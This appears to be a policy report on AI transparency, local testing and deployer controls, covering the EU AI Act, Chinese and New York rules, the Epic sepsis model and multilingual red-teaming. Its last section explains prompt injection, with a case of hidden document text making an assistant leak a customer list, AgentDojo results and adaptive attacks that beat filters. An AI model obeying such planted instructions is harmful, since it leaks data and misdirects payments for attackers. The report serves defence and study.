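Article 86 entitles the applicant to a clear and meaningful explanation from the hospital of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The hospital could explain the system's role by telling her that the tool ranked her 300th and the recruiter read only the top 50 applications.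 It would presumably also have to tell her what counted against her, which it can't do unless the Warsaw firm's tool shows the reasons for a ranking.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Data protection law has a similar right for solely automated decisions. In one case, a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that the customer could demand an intelligible account of how the check had used their personal data. A complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might help. Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with a system's help, which is how most employers use these tools.

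Article 26 notices are required from 2 December 2027, when the other rules for listed uses also start. The right to an explanation under Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so the nurse probably can't use it any earlier. A deployer that breaks Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. That maximum doesn't apply to Article 86, so the penalty for refusing an explanation depends on national law. The nurse can complain to the market surveillance authority, which must take her complaint into account in its work, but she has no right under the Act to a ruling on her own case.

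The notices in Article 50 have applied since August 2026. The provider of a chatbot must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A shop that builds a chatbot on another company's model and offers it under its own name is the provider, while a shop that subscribes to a finished chatbot relies on its supplier to meet this duty. Deployers must themselves inform people, no later than the first exposure, if they use emotion recognition or sort people by biometric features, for example by estimating visitors' ages from their faces.

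The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) recommend forms of notice such as a pop-up before a game starts and a sign where cameras capture faces, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. The update adds that giving notice doesn't make a use lawful. For example, the Act generally bans employers from monitoring their staff's emotions, even if they put up a sign.

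### Labels on generated content

Article 50 divides labelling between providers and deployers. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must add marks that software can detect. Deployers must add a disclosure that people can notice, but only in two cases:

- **Deepfakes**, meaning generated or altered images, audio or video that could pass for real people, places or events. An obviously artistic or satirical work needs only a disclosure that doesn't spoil it.
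- **Text that informs the public on matters of public interest**, unless someone has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility.

Suppose a health ministry uses a chatbot to write a leaflet on vaccination. The ministry must label the leaflet if it publishes the text unread, but not if a doctor reviews it and the ministry takes responsibility for it. This exception makes sense because readers care more about whether the advice is right than about who wrote it. But a ministry could abuse the exception, as an agency can abuse human oversight, by having someone approve texts without reading them.

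A voluntary code of practice covers the technical side of marking and labelling. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, around 190 organisations had signed it by 31 July 2026.

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require services that imitate human writing, voices or faces, among others, to add a label that people can see or hear. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, with details such as the name of the service. Social media platforms have to check uploads for the hidden label and tell viewers when they find one. If the hidden label is missing, the platform labels the content as possibly AI-generated when the uploader declares that AI made it, or as suspected AI-generated content when the platform only detects signs of AI.

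A user in China can ask for a file without the visible label. The service may agree if it makes clear that the user must now label the content, and it must keep a record of the request for at least six months. Investigators can use that record to trace a fake to whoever requested it, as long as that person used a service that follows the rules. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out both the visible label and the one in the metadata, and a screenshot of a labeled image usually doesn't carry over its metadata.

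### Whether labels change what people believe

Labels affect how people see content, though not always usefully. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Altay and Gilardi tested news headlines on nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people consider it less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was only a third as large as that of labelling a headline as false. People assumed that headlines labelled as AI-generated were written by an AI without human supervision.

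In other experiments, labels didn't protect people from persuasion. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments on public policies. Some participants saw a label attributing the message to an AI, some saw one attributing it to a human expert, and some saw no label. The messages shifted opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. More than nine in ten people believed the label they saw, but the labels didn't significantly affect how much they changed their minds.

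In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed participants a deepfake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many participants who had read a warning beforehand, and believed the warning, still let the video influence their judgement of the person's guilt.

These results are compatible. People may reasonably ignore the label on a policy argument, since the argument can be sound whoever wrote it, but a fake confession is no evidence at all. The deepfake experiment is therefore more worrying for labelling laws. All three studies also put the labels where participants would see them, and someone scrolling through a feed may miss them.

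Labels also depend on the honesty of whoever publishes the content. A fraudster who clones a voice to ask for money won't disclose it, and people who get used to labels may mistake an unlabelled fake for real content. The hidden marks are probably more useful against organised deception, because platforms and investigators can search for them automatically.

### China's rules for AI companions

A label does little for someone who knows that a chatbot is a machine but depends on it anyway. China's Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, in force since 15 July 2026, therefore combine disclosure with duties to intervene. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the measures cover services that simulate a personality and provide continuing emotional interaction to the public, but not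 customer service, work assistants or educational tools. The duties fall on whoever provides the service, so a firm that builds a companion on another company's model can't leave them to the model's developer.

| Situation | What the service provider must do |
|---|---|
| Any use | Tell users that they are dealing with AI, let them leave easily and handle complaints within a stated time |
| Signs of dependence or addiction | Show pop-up reminders that the content is AI-generated, and a reminder of the time spent after every two hours of continuous use |
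| Extreme emotions | Respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help |
| Threat to life, such as suicidal intent, or of major financial loss | Intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact |
| Users under 18 | Offer no virtual partners or family members, and provide a separate mode with time limits and parental controls |
| Users under 14 | Also get a guardian's consent for other companion services |

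Providers also may not cultivate emotional dependence or keep users in a conversation they want to leave. This is harder to check than whether a pop-up appears, because the same features, such as remembering birthdays and asking follow-up questions, make a companion both more pleasant and more habit-forming. The rules don't appear to define when friendliness becomes inducement.

The duty to contact someone when a user is in crisis could save lives, and unlike every other measure in this area, it doesn't rely on the user to act. But the provider has to monitor conversations closely enough to detect danger, and a false alarm could reveal a teenager's private thoughts to an abusive parent. Users who know this may hide what they feel or give a false contact.

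Providers must assess a service's safety and report to the provincial internet office before launch, and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that providers have done this. A provider that refuses to correct its faults faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. For a large company, an order to stop the service is a much more serious threat than these fines.

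### New York's hiring law

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has covered tools that score or rank candidates and "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias each year, and must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city can't regulate software companies based elsewhere, so it put every duty on the employers, most of whom lease their tools.

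The audits report impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.70. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to disclose the ratios but sets no minimum.

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an early test of the law. In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each. After checking the findings and contacting the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 notices (3%). Only 11 employers had both. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it probably isn't typical of the job market.

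These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without an audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool is exempt because recruiters give other factors at least as much weight. Employers could also lawfully send notices by email, where the students couldn't see them. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the others are violating the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to a survey, 23 thought the law didn't apply to them.

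The published results look unrepresentative of the market. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.80, yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools, if not most, would fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. Withholding an audit can be a sensible choice for an employer, because the penalty is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while publishing a ratio of 0.70 gives rejected candidates evidence for a lawsuit. A disclosure law without a minimum standard may therefore mostly produce reports from employers with good results.

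More audits appeared later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all they could find as of early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits.

The state comptroller then examined how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025, and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. That department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department has agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations.

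### Public registers

The AI Act requires an EU database of high-risk systems (Articles 49 and 71). Providers must register listed high-risk systems before putting them on the market. They must also register any system with a listed use that they have concluded isn't high-risk, which lets outsiders question that conclusion. Public authorities must register their own use of a high-risk system. If the provider hasn't registered the system, the authority must not use it and must inform the provider or distributor.

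Most of the database will be open to the public and searchable by software. The main exception is entries for policing, migration, asylum and border control, which go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. The people these systems are used on have the most to lose from a wrong decision and are the least able to find out about the system. Critical infrastructure systems go in national registers instead. Private deployers don't have to register, so the nurse could find the Warsaw firm's CV sorter in the database but not learn which private hospitals use it.

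Britain publishes records of what government algorithms do and how they affect decisions, under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site, reports that the records became mandatory in 2025 for central government departments and many of the public bodies attached to them. There were over 70 records in May 2025 and 125 by April 2026. Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* counts 136 records from 73 public bodies.

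It isn't clear what share of the tools in use have published records. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified, and describes the result as a full picture of central government. But the departments identified those tools themselves, as of March 2025, and the target excluded attached bodies. Any tool a department overlooked would be missing from both the register and the target.

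In *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit found 433 AI systems at 70 government organisations, some of them still experiments. Only 5% of the systems were in the country's public algorithm register. No law required registration at the time, so the figure shows how little a mostly voluntary register may contain, but not what a mandatory one would achieve.

Since February 2025, Australian government bodies have had to publish statements on their use of AI. But ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many of these statements are hard to find or not very informative.

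The African Union has proposed registers that would list incidents and complaint routes as well as systems. A claimant who looked up a benefits assistant could see whether it had failed other people and where to object. That information would be more useful than a technical description, but a national government would have to set up the register and keep it current.

### How disclosure can reduce harm

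A notice helps correct a mistake only if the person affected reads it, suspects an error, finds a way to object and reaches someone who can change the decision. New York's law failed at several of these points. The students often couldn't find the notices, none of the audit reports contained enough explanation to guide a candidate, employers generally didn't have to offer another way to apply, and most of the comptroller's test calls were misrouted.

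Losses at each stage compound. Suppose a benefits assistant wrongly refuses 1,000 people. Of these, 500 read the notice, 100 of those readers suspect a mistake, 40 of them complain, and 20 reach someone who reopens the case. Disclosure has then corrected 2% of the errors. If all 1,000 read the notice and the other rates stayed the same, the figure would rise only to 4%. An agency would do better to print a telephone number on every refusal and make sure someone answers it.

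But complaints can also help people other than those who make them. If an official notices that most of the 40 complaints involve foreign documents, and the agency corrects the assistant, later claimants benefit without having read anything. This requires the agency to record complaints in a way that reveals patterns.

Unlike a notice or label, a public register can be useful even if only one person reads it. *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a UK government study of transparency standards, found that members of the public wanted information about algorithms to be available on demand. They expected experts such as journalists and researchers to examine it and raise any concerns. Low visitor numbers are therefore a weak argument against a register. A reporter who wants to investigate a welfare algorithm, or a lawyer who wants to challenge one in court, first has to know that it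 exists.

Without an official register, outsiders have to compile their own. Public Law Project's *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023) describes how the British charity's list grew from 41 government tools to 55 by October 2023. The charity rated 38 of the 55 as low in transparency and only one as high, according to *Updated PLP resource on government's use of automatic decision making*, a post on a forum for welfare advisers. New York's comptroller could find 17 potential problems only because employers had published the audits.

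Finding a system in a public register does not ensure that its problems get fixed. The Government Digital Service has studied whether the British records increase public understanding and trust, but more trust is an improvement only if the tools are trustworthy. A better test would be to count the records that led to a correction, a lawsuit or a cancelled project.

New York City's own agencies have a problem similar to that of its private employers. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on agencies to declare which AI tools they use, and has neither a complete inventory nor a formal process for public concerns. A law passed in 2025 required the city to create an office by June 2026 to evaluate agencies' algorithms and set up a complaints process. By August the city had budgeted for six posts but had announced nothing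 more about the office's work.

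## Testing a system in local conditions

Local validation means testing a bought or imported system on the deployer's own cases, people and languages. An agency can use it to find out whether a benefits assistant works for its claimants, which a public register listing the assistant would not show. The agency's staff might take 300 old claims, decide the right answer to each without seeing the assistant's recommendation, and then count how often the assistant agrees.

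A developer's own tests can't replace this, because they describe only the cases the developer used. Several things may differ elsewhere:

- the people, if a model that reads photographs of skin learned from few dark-skinned patients
- the records, if one hospital types its notes and another scans handwriting
- the language, if a chatbot that is careful in English is less careful in Kiswahili
- the law, if an assistant explains Californian tenancy rules to a tenant in Nairobi
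- ways of working, if a model needs an early blood test and the local laboratory is slow

### What the rules require

None of the four sets of rules gives deployers a general duty to test a system on their own cases before using it.

The EU comes closest to requiring local testing in Article 26(4) of the AI Act, in the amended text from Osborne Clarke. If the deployer of a high-risk system controls the input data (what the system works from, such as CVs), it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. If the Lisbon hospital's scanner cuts off the second page of every paper CV, the hospital has to fix it. If applicants upload their CVs to a website that the Warsaw firm runs, the hospital controls much less, and its duty is probably much smaller. The word "representative" also fits awkwardly here, since a hospital doesn't choose who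 applies for its jobs. Article 26(4) doesn't require the hospital to check whether the tool ranks the CVs fairly in either case.

A duty to test can still arise indirectly, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions. If the Warsaw firm's instructions require a trial on 200 local CVs, the hospital must run one. But a firm that wants to make a sale has a reason to leave out such a requirement.

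Testing for bias also raises a data protection problem. To find out whether the CV sorter disadvantages an ethnic group, the hospital needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU law treats as sensitive, like health and religion. Article 4a, which the 2026 amendment added, lets deployers use sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful or discriminatory bias. Before the amendment, the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's lawmakers explain in a recital that deployers' actions can cause bias too. The permission has six conditions:

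1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
2. The deployer limits reuse of the data and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonyms.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the deployer documents it.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
5. The deployer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
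6. The deployer's records explain why it needed sensitive data.

Many bias tests don't need Article 4a. Gender and age aren't on the EU's list of sensitive data, and the country that issued a diploma usually isn't sensitive either, so the hospital could compare Brazilian and Portuguese diplomas under ordinary data protection rules. Article 4a removes an obstacle for deployers who want to test for bias, but it expressly creates no obligation to do so.

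Chinese officials test AI services before their public release, but they don't test them on each deployer's own users. Vietnam's list of deployer duties doesn't include a local test.

ASEAN's 2024 guide recommends that deployers test regularly for bias and correct any they find. One method it mentions is counterfactual testing, in which the tester changes a single detail and checks whether the decision changes. For example, a lender in Manila could resubmit 100 old loan applications with only the applicant's gender altered. ASEAN's 2025 guide adds that testing at the point of deployment is particularly useful for a generative AI system bought from someone else.

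### The Epic sepsis model

A model used in American hospitals is a well-documented example of what local validation can reveal. Epic Systems, which sells patient record software, developed it to score patients' risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before outsiders had adequately tested it.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 27,697 patients at their own hospital, who had 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.50 and a perfect ranking gives 1.00. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

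With alerts set at a score of 6 or more, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), yet it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, but these were only 7% of the cases.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap between the two AUC figures. Epic had identified sepsis partly from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The model could therefore be counted as correct for flagging patients whom doctors were already treating. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Much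 of the gap may therefore reflect how each side counted sepsis cases rather than anything unusual about Michigan's patients. A hospital that asks a seller how accurate a model is should also ask what the seller counted as a correct prediction.

Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the Epic sepsis model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

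In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four American health systems that had all tuned it first.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
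|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases that began before the model could give a reliable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the new version did better at every one. But hospitals still couldn't safely copy one another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's alert score of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer. The last row of the table reflects differences in how quickly hospitals can produce a blood count, which the model needs to give a reliable score in the first hour.

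Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model locally. They didn't measure whether it saved lives, and they can't tell how it would perform without tuning. According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original version in August 2025. Some may have found that it worked well for their patients, but others may never have checked.

### How many hospitals test

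Most American hospitals report some testing. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed surveys of hospitals that use AI to predict things such as patients' risks and missed appointments.

| Share of hospitals that tested | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Any models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| All or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
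| Any models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| All or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |

These figures probably overstate how much testing hospitals do. Only about half of the hospitals surveyed in 2024 responded, they reported on their own testing, and they could count a very basic check as an evaluation. That year, 15% didn't know whether they had tested for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether they had tested for bias.

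Small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals were less likely to report testing. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota, who led a study of the 2023 survey, points out that hospitals with fewer resources buy products "off the shelf" that may not suit their patients. The hospitals that may most need local validation are therefore the least likely to do it. A provincial hospital in Kenya or Laos is probably in a worse position.

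### Safety in other languages

Developers train and test models mostly in English, so safeguards may be weaker in other languages. Government testing institutes examined this in a joint exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). They tested two open-weight models with over 6,000 newly translated prompts. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) lists the ten languages in *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Both human reviewers and a language model judged the answers.

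The models' safety behaviour varied between languages, so a good result in English is weak evidence of safety in Malay. But a Kenyan hospital buying a model in December 2026 can't use these results to choose one, because the exercise covered only two models and began before February 2025. Kenya was the only African country to take part, Kiswahili was the only language of African origin, and Malay was the only one from Southeast Asia. Speakers of Hausa, Amharic, Vietnamese or Thai have to rely on other tests, if there are any. Segun and colleagues' proposal for test sets in at least 25 African languages would fill part of this gap.

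Translation alone doesn't capture local prejudices, because a stereotype about a Filipino province may have no English equivalent. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, has therefore asked people from the region to red-team AI systems, which means deliberately trying to make them fail. Before the first exercise, participants helped to identify the three biases of most concern in each of nine Asian countries, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*. In November 2024, experts in language, culture and AI from those countries tested four language models for harmful stereotypes. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* reports over 1,000 prompts, in English and regional languages, that drew out a harmful stereotype. More than 300 people from seven of the countries then joined an online round.

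These successes show that the fault exists but not how often ordinary users will encounter it, since the testers were looking for it. The exercise is most useful as a source of questions that a deployer in Manila or Hanoi could put to a model before buying it.

The second exercise tested finished applications rather than models. Over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries looked for leaks of private data, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the exercise found inconsistent security behaviour and inadequate protection across languages. Integrators therefore can't assume that a product built on a safe model will be safe in every language their customers speak.

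Local trials can also show that an imported model helps. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported on a trial covering 39,849 patient visits to 15 clinics. Some clinicians had a tool built on an OpenAI model that warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed visits found that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The trial is much stronger evidence for a Kenyan clinic than a high score on an American medical exam, although OpenAI had an interest in a good result and fewer errors don't prove that patients recovered better.

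### What a small test can show

Suppose a health ministry tests a chatbot on 300 patients' questions and finds no dangerous answers. The true failure rate could still be about 1%. If *p* is the chance of a dangerous answer to any one question, the chance of 300 safe answers in a row is:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

When *p* is 1%, this comes to about 4.9%, so a chatbot that fails once in 100 questions would pass the test about one time in 20, which is the usual limit for 95% confidence. If a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of cases gives roughly the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence. The table applies this to a chatbot that answers 100,000 questions a year.

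| Cases tested, with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible | Dangerous answers a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

A small test reliably catches only frequent failures. If the chatbot gave dangerous answers to 5% of questions, a 300-question test would almost certainly reveal the problem. But if it gave them to one question in 1,000, it would have a 74% chance of passing the same test without a failure.

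The ministry can test for rare harms more effectively by choosing its cases. Suppose one question in 1,000 comes from someone who is suicidal. A random sample of 300 questions would probably include none of these. If the ministry instead tests 300 realistic messages from people in crisis and finds no dangerous answers, it can be fairly confident that the chatbot answers fewer than 1% of such messages dangerously, or fewer than one in 100,000 of all questions. It still needs a random sample to look for dangers it has not thought of.

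These figures hold only if the test cases resemble real use and reviewers notice every failure. Three hundred tidy questions written by ministry staff show little about how the chatbot handles misspelt messages that mix two languages.

Results for smaller groups are less certain. If only 30 of the 300 questions are in a minority language and the system answers them all correctly, its true failure rate in that language could still be nearly 10%. Comparing groups takes even more cases. Suppose the CV sorter wrongly rejects 10% of good nurses with Portuguese diplomas and 15% of good nurses with Brazilian ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard, the hospital would need nearly 700 good nurses from each group, and it may not get that many applicants with Brazilian diplomas in ten years.

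### Sharing the cost

Small deployers can reasonably object that they lack the time and staff for this much testing. If a doctor takes ten minutes to judge each answer, 300 answers take 50 hours, and a second opinion on each doubles that. A rural clinic may have one doctor and no statistician. A strict duty to test might lead it to give up a useful tool, or to buy a certificate from a consultant who barely examines the system.

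However, much of the work needs doing only once. ASEAN's 2025 guide proposes regional test sets that reflect local languages and cultures, and an agreed list of testing tools. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation already offers Project Moonshot, a free toolkit (unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI) that runs standard tests and reports the results in terms managers can understand. DIGITIMES (2025) reports that Singapore has also drafted a starter kit for testing generative AI applications, based on a pilot with real products.

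Developers can tune their models to a published test set, so its organisers should keep some questions secret and replace others regularly. A shared set also can't reproduce a particular clinic's records or patients, so the clinic should test the system on perhaps 50 of its own cases. This would take about a day and should expose gross failures.

Regional laboratories could supply the statisticians. ASEAN's guide acknowledges that the region needs enough independent testers, so this would take time. Privacy is another difficulty, since Article 4a's conditions would seem to prevent a European hospital from sending sensitive data to a laboratory. Wong and colleagues avoided a similar problem by having each health system analyse its own patients and pooling only the results. A laboratory could write one test for ten hospitals to run on their own computers, and combine the results. If each hospital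 had 70 good nurses with Brazilian diplomas, together they would have the 700 that none could find alone.

Deployers also need to test again after each update, so their contracts should require advance notice. Re-testing takes much less work than the first test if the deployer keeps its test cases and their correct answers. If an update changes 15 of a benefits assistant's 300 recommendations, caseworkers need to read only those 15, which takes two and a half hours at ten minutes each. This saves less time with a chatbot, because its wording may change every time even if its advice doesn't. The correct answers can also go out of date. When parliament changes the benefit rules, an assistant that hasn't changed may start giving wrong advice, and the agency can't detect the errors by re-testing until it updates the answers in its test cases.

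## Limiting what a deployed system can access and do

A benefits assistant that passes a 300-case test can still fail on the next claim. The agency using it can't remove hazards that arose in training, but it can limit the damage a failure causes. An assistant that can only read one claim and write a recommendation may give bad advice, but one that can also change bank details and make payments may send the money to a thief.

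These limits matter more as deployers move from chatbots to AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as email, databases and payment systems.

### Controls outside the model

A deployer can apply all of these controls without altering the model:

| Control | How a benefits agency might use it |
|---|---|
| Data access | The assistant can open the claim it is working on, but no other files |
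| Tools | It can draft letters but not send them |
| Approval | A caseworker confirms every change of bank details |
| Spending and rate limits | It can pay at most €500 at a time, 40 times an hour |
| Input and output filters | Software checks uploads for suspicious instructions and blocks answers that contain another person's data |
| Separation | It runs on a network with no connection to the tax records |
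| Patching and access control | Staff install security updates quickly, use two-step logins and cancel old passwords |

A limit is much stronger if ordinary software enforces it. If the payment system rejects anything above €500, nothing the model writes can change that. A model that is only told never to pay more than €500 may do so anyway.

Spending and rate limits also let the agency calculate its worst case:

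largest loss = largest payment × payments per hour × hours until someone stops the system

With the limits in the table and a manager who checks the totals every four hours, the assistant can lose at most 500 × 40 × 4 = €80,000. Checking every two hours would halve that. The limits also cause some delay, since a person has to handle every legitimate payment of €700.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads, such as a web page, an email or a CV. It works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is processing as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. In 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, a Korean lawyer gives the example of an assistant that summarises a business partner's document. The document contains a hidden instruction to send the customer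 list to an outside address, and the assistant treats it as a legitimate order. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, so anyone who can submit a claim to a benefits agency can try the same attack there.

Filters catch some of these attempts, but an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a filter stops 95% of hidden instructions, and the attacker sends 20 documents that each word the instruction differently. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one document gets through is:

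1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

With 100 documents, the chance is over 99%. A filter that stops 99% would still probably miss at least one in 100.

An assistant that can't open the customer list, or can't send anything outside the organisation, can't leak the list even if a document it reads contains instructions to do so. This is a reason to set separate permissions for viewing and changing data, and for drafting and sending messages. Meta's rule of thumb is that an agent working without human supervision should have no more than two of three abilities: reading untrusted material, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside. A benefits assistant has to read claimants' uploads and open their files, so under this rule it shouldn't send messages or make payments without a person's approval.

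AgentDojo, a 2024 test by researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs, measured how much such defences help. Simulated agents carried out tasks such as banking and booking travel, with hostile instructions planted in what they read. Roughly half of the attacks succeeded against an undefended agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A filter that looked for injected instructions cut this to about 8%, but raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer of its ordinary tasks. Making the agent choose its tools before it read outside material, and blocking all the others, cut successful attacks to about 7% without that drop in completed tasks.

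Restricting an agent's tools does not prevent every attack. In 17% of the test cases, the tools that the agent needed for its task were also enough to carry out the attack. An agent that pays invoices needs access to a payment tool, so it should also have spending limits and require approval for payments. Restricting tools also doesn't stop hidden text in a CV from getting its author ranked first, because a system that screens applicants has to be able to rank them.

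GPT-4o is now an old model, and AgentDojo's attacks weren't tailored to each defence. In 2025 a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tailored attacks to 12 published defences, which were mostly special prompts, extra training and filters. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. A deployer should probably assume that a determined attacker will get past its filters, and give a system only the permissions it could tolerate an attacker having.

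### Hosted models and downloaded weights

Permissions work the same way for hosted and downloaded models, but a deployer that downloads the weights does not get the developer's filters and abuse monitoring. It has to add its own filters, watch for misuse, limit each user's requests and patch the software that runs the model. If a cloud company hosts an open-weight model, the deployer should ask which of these jobs the company does.

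The agency needs its own controls even if it uses the best-guarded hosted model. The developer's filters target harms such as malware. A request to change a claimant's bank details looks ordinary, and only the agency knows whether the claimant asked for the change.

A downloaded model can run on machines with no internet connection. This is a security advantage because an injected instruction then can't send claimants' files to an outsider, although it could still corrupt records inside the agency.

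Models also differ in how well they resist injection. In September 2025 CAISI, the American government's testing institute, reported on tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. The comparison came from an American agency and is more than a year old, so it is a poor guide to the models available in December 2026. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 covered the model's hacking skills, not its resistance to injection. A deployer that downloads a model therefore has to test its resistance to injection itself, with the filters and permissions it plans to use.

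### Singapore's framework for AI agents

Singapore has published detailed advice on these controls. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is for organisations that deploy agents, including those that buy them from someone else. The government launched it at Davos on 22 January and called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework is voluntary. It asks deployers to consider the following:

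- **Choice of task.** The risk is higher if the agent handles sensitive data, connects to outside systems, can change data as well as read them, takes actions that are hard to reverse, or plans its own steps.
- **Minimum access.** The agent gets only the tools and data it needs. It follows a set procedure where one exists, and runs risky work such as executing code in an isolated environment.
- **Identity.** Each agent has its own identity, which may need to be tied to a person or department that answers for it. Nobody should be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves.
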